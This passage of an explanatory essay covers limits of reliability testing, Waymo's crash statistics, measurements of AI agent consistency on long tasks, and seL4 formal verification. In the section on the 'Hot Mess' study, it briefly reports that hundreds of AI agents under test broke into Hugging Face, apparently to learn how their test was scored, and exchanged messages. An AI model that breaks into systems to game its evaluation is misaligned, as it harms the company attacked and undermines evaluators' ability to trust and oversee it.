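| 10⁻⁷ | 5,300 years | 53 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 525,000 years | 5,300 years |

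The last row is close to a real requirement. US aviation rules call for fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour in airliners, though the figure formally excludes software faults. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extravagant than it looks. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

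Testing extra copies at the same time shortens the test only if their results are independent. A thousand copies of a program that all receive the same inputs will reveal a design fault no sooner than one copy would.

The same test applies to design faults in software, whose failure rate depends on how often the triggering inputs arrive. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, work out that rate. If K inputs arrive per hour, more or less at random, and a fraction p of them trigger a fault, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

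1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − exp(−Kpt),

so the failure rate λ is Kp.

A flight-control program may take in ten inputs a second. If it must fail on no more than one ten-hour flight in a billion, p has to be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, which is ten times stricter than the last row of the table. In Butler and Finelli's example, testers running one copy in real time would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought that test budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies of such expensive equipment.

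Testing takes much less time for a machine that acts rarely and computes quickly. If a program with the same target receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls to about 16 months. Emergency systems are often like this. British guidance for nuclear power stations told assessors never to assume that safety software fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000. Showing that level with 99 percent confidence takes about 46,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, or 32 days at a minute each. Showing one failure in a billion demands, the level required of a proposed British reactor's protection system, would take almost 9,000 years at the same rate.

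Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. He worries that standards will therefore never require it, and that engineers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk. This doesn't really contradict the NASA paper, which was about fast systems with extreme reliability targets.

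Cheaper computers have also raised the limit on what testing can establish. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that engineers can now run very long tests on simulated hardware. The main doubts are then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that checks the results would detect a wrong one. Littlewood and Strigini also complain that readers had credited them with a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, when they had only shown how much evidence each claim needs.

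### Even odds

A failure-free test gives 99 percent confidence if a machine that falls short of the required reliability would fail it at least 99 times in 100. The chance that a passing machine is good enough may not be 99 percent, because it also depends on how likely the machine was to be good before the test. If a factory makes almost nothing but bad machines, most of those that pass are bad ones that passed by chance.

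Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a curve that describes how plausible each failure rate λ is before the test. After t₀ hours without a failure, one multiplies the height of the curve at each λ by exp(−λt₀), the probability that a machine with that rate survives those hours, and rescales the result so that the total probability is one.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what somebody should conclude who starts from complete ignorance, which they represented by a flat prior that treats all failure rates alike. After the test, the curve is t₀ exp(−λt₀). The probability R that the machine survives another t hours is its survival probability exp(−λt), averaged over this curve:

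R = ∫ exp(−λt) × t₀ exp(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t).

By this estimate, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 99 percent chance of surviving another 10 hours, an even chance of surviving another 1,000, and a 0.1 percent chance of surviving another million. To have even odds of surviving another billion hours, the program would first have to run for a billion hours without failing.

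A flat prior makes a rate between 1,000 and 1,001 failures per hour as plausible as a rate between 0 and 1, and Littlewood and Strigini themselves call it rather unrealistic. So they also worked out what an engineer would need to believe beforehand to be satisfied with a short test. In their example, the requirement is a 50 percent chance of surviving a million hours, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. With one prior that just meets the requirement after the test, the engineer already put that chance at 46 percent before the test, so the test added four percentage points. With priors of other shapes in the same family, the test added even less.

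Such a strong belief could come from the record of a development method. If a method has produced n systems, all successful, and nothing was known beforehand about how often it succeeds, the expected probability of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten, a good record for a method, give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure, far from one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini add that few methods had any recorded successes of the required kind.

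### Counting the faults that remain

The failure-free test ignores the history of a program's earlier failures. In the 1970s, researchers tried to use that history, since a program usually fails less and less often as programmers correct it. The best-known early model, by Jelinski and Moranda, dates from 1972. Tian (2005), in *Software Reliability and Safety*, gives its formula for the failure rate before the i-th failure:

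λᵢ = φ(N − (i − 1)).

Jelinski and Moranda assumed that a program starts with N faults, that each fault adds φ to the failure rate, and that programmers remove one fault after each failure and never add a new one. If a program starts with 20 faults and φ is 0.01 per hour, it first fails after 5 hours on average. When ten faults remain, the average wait for the next failure is 10 hours, and when one remains it is 100. Engineers don't know N or φ in advance, so they estimate both from the times between failures so far, then calculate how many faults remain and how long it will take to find them.

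The estimates are often poor. *Software models*, a study of how to fit the formula to data, reports that the standard method often gives misleading answers and occasionally estimates an infinite number of faults when the times between failures show no tendency to lengthen. It is also unclear which times to use. The Shape of Code's *Deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025) observes that papers on such models rarely discuss how much of the program the tests exercised, or whether the tests resembled what customers do.

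The more serious problem is the single φ, which assumes that every fault is equally likely to cause a failure. Nagel and Skrivan tested this assumption for NASA by running programs repeatedly on random inputs and measuring the failure rate at each stage of correction. At successive stages, one program failed on 98 percent of inputs, then 11 percent, 0.26 percent, 0.21 percent, 0.12 percent and 0.08 percent. If every fault had contributed equally, the failure rate would have fallen in equal steps. Their report, *Software reliability*, concludes that the wide variation "invalidates many of the popular software reliability models now in use".

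In 1984 E. N. Adams of IBM published data from large systems in use by customers. About a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault gives a failure rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, about 20 times the aviation target. A program with 1,000 such faults fails about once every five years. A given fault takes about 5,000 years of running to find, and removing it lowers the program's failure rate by only a thousandth.

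Testing finds the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command-and-control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units of running time after 40 failures and 1,054 after 130. Reaching the 130th failure took almost twelve times as much testing as reaching the 40th, but the mean time rose less than fourfold.

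Later models allowed for faults that cause failures at different rates, and by 1993 engineers could often predict moderate levels of reliability quite accurately and tell which predictions to trust. Establishing high reliability by testing still takes impractically long. Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to Nagel and Skrivan's figures in which each correction cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. On that curve the program reaches their aviation target after 23 corrections, but the tester would need 340,000 years to find the 23rd fault. For the six programs in the experiment, finding the last fault that had to be corrected would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

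Writing several versions of the software and letting them vote doesn't help either, because testers must still establish how often the versions fail together. Suppose that three versions each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures were independent, two would fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If two actually failed together once in 100,000 hours, a year of continuous testing would still have about a 90% chance of showing no joint failure. A team that took this result as proof of independence would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

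### 275 million miles

Cars are a more promising case than aircraft, since human drivers have set a standard far less strict than 10⁻⁹. In the United States, about 1.09 people die on the roads for every 100 million miles driven. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applied the failure-free test to self-driving cars, with miles in place of hours. For 95 percent confidence, the cars must drive 3/λ miles without a death, which the report calculated as 275 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary for engineers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12 and a half years to cover that distance. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles.

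That test shows only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Measuring their death rate to within about 20 percent requires roughly 96 deaths, or nearly 9 billion miles at the human rate, because chance typically shifts a count of n by about √n. Injury rates take less driving to test. Police recorded about 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so 4 million miles without one would be enough to rule out the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before the cars went on sale, at least for deaths and injuries.

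*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a message in which Strigini defended the argument on an engineers' mailing list. He thought the conclusion was right if miles without an accident are the only evidence, and he pointed out that it assumes neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test.

### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. That is almost exactly the distance RAND calculated a fleet would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Paying passengers rode for many of those miles, so Waymo collected most of its evidence after putting the cars into service.

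Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars' crash rate with that of human drivers, which it calculates from police records and official estimates of miles driven. The human rate covers only passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because the US road-safety agency estimates that 32 percent of them are not reported to the police. The counts in the first three rows below are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages.

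| Kind of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | −95% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

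All of these differences are statistically significant. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Without the correction for unreported injuries, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. The reduction is smallest, at 48 percent, for crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another. There were 9 head-on crashes that opened an airbag, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

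Small numbers also make some single-city results look better than they are. Waymo reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but at the human rate its cars would have had only about two. A driver no better than average would have had about a 15 percent chance of having none.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a significant difference. It has driven 271 million miles, close to the RAND figure of 275 million, but that figure applies only if nobody dies. After a single death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. At the national average, about three deaths would occur over 271 million miles. An average driver would have none about 5 percent of the time and no more than one about 20 percent of the time. The national average is also the wrong comparison for cars that have driven mainly on city streets in five areas.

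Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. The data do have gaps. Waymo does the analysis itself, although it uses crash reports that federal rules require it to file, and other researchers can download them and repeat the calculation. Nobody has corrected the benchmark for time of day. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and people in old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, suggests that the age of the cars explains little of the difference. Waymo's cars led to 92 percent fewer injury claims than all drivers and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models.

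The figures also cover only crashes, so they leave out the cars that blocked junctions during San Francisco's power failure in December 2025 unless a crash resulted. Still, none of these objections is enough to account for the gap in injuries on the kinds of streets where Waymo operates.

### New software and new roads

Waymo's totals combine every version of its software since the service began. Strictly, the failure-free test starts again at zero with each change to the program, because the new version may be worse than the last. Littlewood and Strigini stress that there is no limit to the damage a bad correction can do. They also cite evidence that large programs can reach a stage where a correction is as likely to make the program worse as better.

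Waymo was driving over 4 million miles a week when it published its update at 170 million miles. At that pace, the RAND test for deaths would require the company to keep its software unchanged for 16 months, leaving known faults unfixed. A release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would probably be noticed within about a month, but one that doubled the rate of deaths could go unnoticed for years.

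The combined record is better evidence about how the company develops and checks software than about any one release. If 100 releases in a row had been good, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) rule would give the next one about a 99 percent chance of being good. That estimate holds only if the next release is similar to the previous ones. A release with a small adjustment probably is, but one with a new set of sensors or a rewritten planning system may not be, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how similar two programs are.

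Changed conditions raise the same difficulty. In 1993 engineers had no method for using test results from one environment to predict results in another. In an earlier update, Waymo (2026) presented its expansion as a success in new conditions. It had connected its Bay Area territory, begun to serve airports and driven 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, where its cars had 86 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. This is evidence that the system works well in new places, but Waymo obtained it by driving in Atlanta rather than by predicting it from results elsewhere.

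A percentage reduction in crashes measured in one city can't be assumed to hold in another. In the newer figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 2.49 in Los Angeles and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's rate varies only between 0.52 and 0.86 across its five areas and is highest in Los Angeles. Waymo's rate is therefore 90 percent lower than the human rate in San Francisco but 65 percent lower in Los Angeles. None of the cities gets much snow, and the comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo has too few miles there.

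### Starting from something better than ignorance

Few people would judge a new car by its accident-free miles alone. Bayesian statistics can take other evidence into account, but it requires a full prior distribution for the failure rate, and assessors can choose one that gives the answer they want. Littlewood and others at City, University of London, later developed conservative Bayesian inference to prevent this. The assessor makes one modest claim about the failure rate, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with that claim.

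Suppose that, before any test drive, an assessor is sure with probability θ that the car's death rate is no higher than ε, which is well below the rate λ that the assessor wants to rule out. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, because within the acceptable range that is where a clean record is least likely. It puts the remaining doubt, 1 − θ, just above λ, because among the unacceptable rates that is where a clean record is most likely, and so the doubt is hardest to dispel. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

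θ/(1 − θ) × exp((λ − ε)n).

Let λ be the human death rate and ε a tenth of it. For the assessor to end up 95 percent sure, the car must drive the following distances without a death:

| Confidence before the test that the car is ten times safer than people | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 159 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

An assessor with 50 percent confidence needs slightly more miles than in the RAND calculation. At 90 percent, the test becomes feasible for a large fleet. The belief must include a margin, however, because if the assessor is sure only that the car is no worse than a person, then ε equals λ, the exponential is 1, and no number of clean miles raises the confidence.

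The method therefore still needs evidence for the 90 percent. For Waymo, the best evidence is probably its record on serious injuries. It had about 3 serious crashes where the human rate predicts 58, so even allowing for chance, the true reduction is unlikely to be less than about 85 percent. If fatal crashes fell in proportion, this record would provide most of the evidence needed for a lower death rate, but a machine might avoid the common serious crashes and still make rare mistakes that kill. Waymo also reports a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This evidence is weaker because it comes from the company's own model of those crashes and leaves out any new kinds of crash that the machine might cause.

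The same reasoning helps much less for aircraft software. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults, and wants to be 99 percent sure that its failure rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour. The test then takes about 274,000 years instead of 525,000. If the assessor can test for only one year, they must be 98.99999 percent sure that the program has no dangerous faults before the test begins.

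## How consistent are AI agents on long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running a command, editing a file or opening a web page, and chooses each action after getting the result of the previous one. If every step has to be right, the agent is a series system and the product rule applies to its steps. With 99 percent success per step, it completes a 100-step task about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 500-step task less than 1 percent of the time.

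Estimates that treat every mistake as permanent are usually too pessimistic, because agents repair some of their mistakes. When a program crashes, for example, the agent can read the error message and try again. If an agent makes a mistake on one step in 100 but repairs nine mistakes in ten, only one step in 1,000 leaves an unrepaired mistake, and the agent completes 90 percent of 100-step tasks. If it repairs half of its mistakes, it completes 61 percent. However, some mistakes produce no error message, and others, such as emailing the wrong customer, can't be undone.

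Mistakes also concentrate on certain tasks. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks and errs on 2 percent of the steps in the other half. It gets 99 percent of steps right overall. If each task has 100 steps, it completes all of the first half and 13 percent of the second, or 57 percent in total.

METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models, has agents attempt each of its tasks six times. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to three hours. It always failed on about another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, all six attempts would have ended the same way on only about 3 percent of the tasks.

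### Half the time or four times in five

METR estimates a time horizon for each model. It pays skilled people to do the tasks, records how long they take, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the logarithm of that time. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Task length here indicates difficulty for a person, and agents usually finish several times faster.

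Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, meaning it had about even odds of completing work that takes a person two working days. Its 80 percent horizon, the length of task it could complete four times in five, was much shorter. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives it as more than three hours, and Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives it as four.

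The series model already predicts much of this gap. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ per hour of human work, its chance of success is exp(−λt). That falls to 80 percent at about a third of the length at which it falls to 50 percent, or about five hours in this case. The remaining difference probably arises because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. If λ varies from task to task along an exponential curve, the average chance of success for a model with a 50 percent horizon of h hours is

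h/(h + t).

Littlewood and Strigini derived the same formula for a program whose failure rate is unknown. With h = 16, the formula gives 80 percent success at four hours, which matches Naam's figure. The gap is therefore not evidence that the model is especially erratic. But since 16 hours is only a lower limit, the true gap may be wider.

On the same curve, success reaches 99 percent only for tasks of about ten minutes. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, all very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then climbs steadily. A slight change in a model's success rate could therefore move its 99 percent horizon from 2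 minutes to 30. For the same reason, progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was much easier than progress from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

METR attaches several other caveats to its figures:

- Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.
- The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Horizons in other fields may be very different.
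- The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the result. When METR judged the work as a whole instead, the agents did substantially worse.
- The people who set the times came to the tasks without background knowledge, as a new employee would. Someone who knew the project would often be faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that required judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

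### Taking success out of the score

A time horizon reflects both how capable an agent is and how consistently it performs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They took four ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into twelve measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Dimension | Measure | What earns a high score |
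|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Types of action | Runs use a similar mix of actions |
| | Order of actions | Runs take those actions in a similar order |
| | Resources | Time and cost vary little between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy holds up when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | Accuracy holds up when data formats and tool names change |
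| | Prompt | Accuracy holds up when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to 1 for successes and 0 for failures |
| Safety | Compliance | The agent breaks no rules |
| | Harm severity | Any violations are mild |

"Predictability" here means only whether a user can tell from an agent's own confidence when it is likely to fail. An agent that always reports 70 percent confidence and succeeds 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user identify the failures.

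"Reliability" also differs from its usual engineering sense, because an agent can score well without succeeding. If it succeeds in a fraction p of the runs of a task, its outcome consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. Four successes in five runs give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. Two agents could both have 60 percent accuracy, one by solving the same 60 percent of tasks every time and the other by succeeding in three runs out of five on every task. The first would score 1 and the second 0.04. The study used only five runs per task, which slightly raises the scores of erratic agents. An agent with a 50 percent chance of success on each run would average 0.2 rather than 0, because five runs can't split evenly.

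The team used two benchmarks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team kept only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

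Besides the five ordinary runs, the researchers ran every task with five rewordings of the instructions. They also made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent and changed the format of the data. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, so the remaining variation came from sources such as batching on the server. They note that this setting may make the agents look steadier than in normal use.

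Reliability rose much more slowly than accuracy. Over 24 months of releases, the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of independent attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once in five attempts, but has only a 33 percent chance of succeeding in all five. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

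Agents handled broken tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was worded differently. Newer models were much better calibrated and broke fewer rules. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Some of the flat trend comes from how the overall score is calculated. It averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, and leaves out safety because an average would hide rare disasters. Resistance to tool faults and to changed formats together make up two ninths of the score, and most models were already near the maximum on both, so they had little room to improve. Outcome consistency, which probably matters most to someone who hands over a task, counts for only one ninth. It was also low by itself, so the main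 finding doesn't depend on the weights. The study used only two benchmarks and one way of connecting each model to its tools, and a language model judged the rule violations.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

An agent can fail in the same way every time or differently on each attempt. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured which kind of failure dominates, to find out whether highly capable AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" that pursues no goal.

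They borrowed a formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually average over many trained models, but this study ran one model at least 30 times on each question. Its main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the total error.

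Suppose an agent's code passes a certain check with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence, the variance's share of the error, is therefore p. Over many checks, it is roughly the chance that another attempt would pass a check that the agent has just failed. It is 0 if every failure would recur and close to 1 if almost none would.

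The study tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its failures varied. When asked an open-ended question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time.

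Models usually reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median length. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although both groups were about equally accurate. This is the study's best evidence that length is linked to incoherence apart from difficulty, but it does not establish the cause. Long reasoning may make a model more incoherent, or a model may reason longer when it is switching between answers.

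As Qwen3 models grew, up to 32 billion weights, their errors on easy questions became more repeatable. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed the same or rose, but that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to that point, and their bias shrank faster than their variance, meaning they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

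Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to the science questions reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but left bias unchanged. Like voting among copies of a program, averaging removes scattered errors but not shared ones. Hägele and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the world often can't average over attempts, because nobody can reset the world for another try.

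They conclude that future failures are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their measure supports this conclusion less well than it seems to.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that is random, so it can rise while the total error falls. Suppose a model fails 30 percent of checks, always the same ones, and its successor fails only 5 percent, at random. The successor is better in every practical way, but error-incoherence has risen from 0 to about 0.95. A rising share may therefore just mean that training removes repeated mistakes before random ones.

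Bias is also different from having a goal. A model that always picks the same plausible wrong answer may lack the information needed to choose the right one. An agent that pursues the same bad goal in a different way each time could show a lot of variance.

The tasks also gave the models little chance to show wrong goals. They had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives were not seriously wrong for these tasks. Where the objective is wrong, they would expect bias to dominate as models improve. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to learn how their test was scored. The agents had exchanged messages, so their actions were not independent, but an unwanted act by hundreds of agents looks more like a shared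 bias than noise.

All the models date from 2025 and most of the tasks were short, so the study is weak evidence about agents that work for hours.

### With a person's help

OpenAI's post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The agents' success rate without help on these tasks was therefore less than half their overall success rate.

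An intervention does not always mean that the agent made a mistake, since researchers also change their minds about what they want. The figures are estimates, because OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the outcomes and estimated how long a person would have needed. It left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

A November update, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), gives success rates for agents working on their own. The last row below shows the series model's predictions for the longer tasks. Under that model, doubling a task's length should square the chance of success.

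| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 4–8 hours, series prediction | 5% | 21% |

Success falls as tasks get longer, but more slowly than the series model predicts. Researchers may give agents long tasks only when the tasks suit them, which would raise the success rate in that category. Success also varies widely with the kind of work. In October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

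The 50 percent horizon at OpenAI was therefore probably a little under three hours, compared with at least 16 hours for Mythos on METR's tasks. The gap is larger at 80 percent, where Naam estimates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear or impossible requests, and about nine minutes at Google. He calculates that projections from METR's data are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He acknowledges that METR's times can be up to ten times those of an expert who knows the field, but even a tenfold correction would leave a three- to fourfold gap.

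Naam also argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is widening. The evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI wrote in its September post that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level tasks as the year went on, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents improved.

### More failure or more variation?

The figures from METR and OpenAI leave little doubt that agents fail more often on longer tasks. Whether their results also vary more depends on how good the agent is. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the variance of its results is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5 and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. As tasks get longer, a strong agent's results vary more because it moves from near-certain success towards even odds, while a weak agent's results vary less because it moves from mixed results towards constant failure. This may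 be why Rabanser and colleagues found that outcome consistency on GAIA rose steadily with difficulty for some models and fell steadily for others. For most models, the time and money spent also became less predictable on the hardest tasks.

People mostly want to give agents the longest tasks they have a fair chance of completing. In that range, longer tasks bring both more failures and more varied results. How much retrying helps depends on whether an agent fails every time or only sometimes. Running GPT-5 again could produce successes on some of the third of METR's tasks where its results were mixed, but not on the third where it always failed. For retries to be useful, someone must also be able to tell which attempt worked. METR's tasks have automatic checks, but much office work does not, and on GAIA the agents' own confidence had not become a better guide to success.

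## On what grounds can an autonomous machine be trusted?

People often have to decide whether to rely on a machine long before testing can show whether it is reliable, so engineers look for other reasons to trust it. They may prove that a program meets its specification, limit what the machine can do, put a person in charge of it, or write an argument that it is safe enough and have others examine it.

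### Proving a program correct

In 2009, researchers proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel of nearly 9,000 lines of code, was correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one mistake in it can corrupt everything else on the computer. seL4 does little beyond running programs, passing messages between them and stopping each one from using memory or devices without permission.

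*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick et al., 2014) describes three versions of the kernel: a specification of what each operation should do, a detailed design in the programming language Haskell, and the final program in C. Klein and colleagues proved that the C program can do only what the design can do, and that the design can do only what the specification allows, so the C program never departs from the specification. Isabelle/HOL, a proof-checking program, verified these steps.

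The proof covers far more states than anyone could list because it relies on invariants, which are statements that hold before and after every operation. One invariant might be that no block of memory marked as free is in use. If that is true when the kernel starts, and no operation can make it false, it stays true after any sequence of operations.

Writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took about 20, of which nine went into general tools. Before the team began to verify the C code, student projects and the work of moving the kernel to another type of processor had revealed 16 defects in it. The proof revealed another 144. Most were slips. For instance, one type of chip returns 255 when no interrupt is waiting, but in one place the code checked for zero. Changing a verified program also takes a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5 percent of the code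 but broke so many invariants that repairing the proof took about a person-year.

According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found the verified code to depart from its specification in more than 15 years of testing and use since 2009. Over the same period, developers have found defects in every kind of code that the proof leaves out. The Foundation promotes the kernel, but the contrast is hard to dismiss because both kinds of code come from the same project.

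The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs leave unverified. They assume that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, and that the hardware works. In July 2026 the assumption about caches turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a fault in the cache operations on some 32-bit Arm chips that let a program with enough authority crash the whole system. The fault had been in every earlier version, including the verified ones. Processors that silently miscalculate would violate the assumption about hardware.

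A proof about a kernel is useful because the kernel can isolate programs that nobody has verified. In 2013 professional hackers working for the US Defense Department broke into the computers of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, an autonomous helicopter, and could have crashed it or flown it wherever they liked. Engineers then rebuilt its software on the verified kernel seL4. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, explains the approach with a smaller drone. The camera software and other untrusted programs run in a sealed compartment, and only one small trusted component can pass commands to the flight computer. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked its mission computer. They took over some subsystems but could not affect safe flight, even though most of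 the helicopter's software was still unverified.

The proof does not show that the helicopter flies well, because seL4's specification covers only the kernel. In a talk listed in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Anjana Rajan warns that the whole system may remain unpredictable even when every component behaves exactly as proven. Learned components raise a more basic difficulty, because nobody has written a logical definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, as one can for which program may write to which block of memory. Without such a definition, one can prove only narrower properties of a vision network, such as how much a small change in the image can alter the output.

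### A simple controller in charge of a complex one

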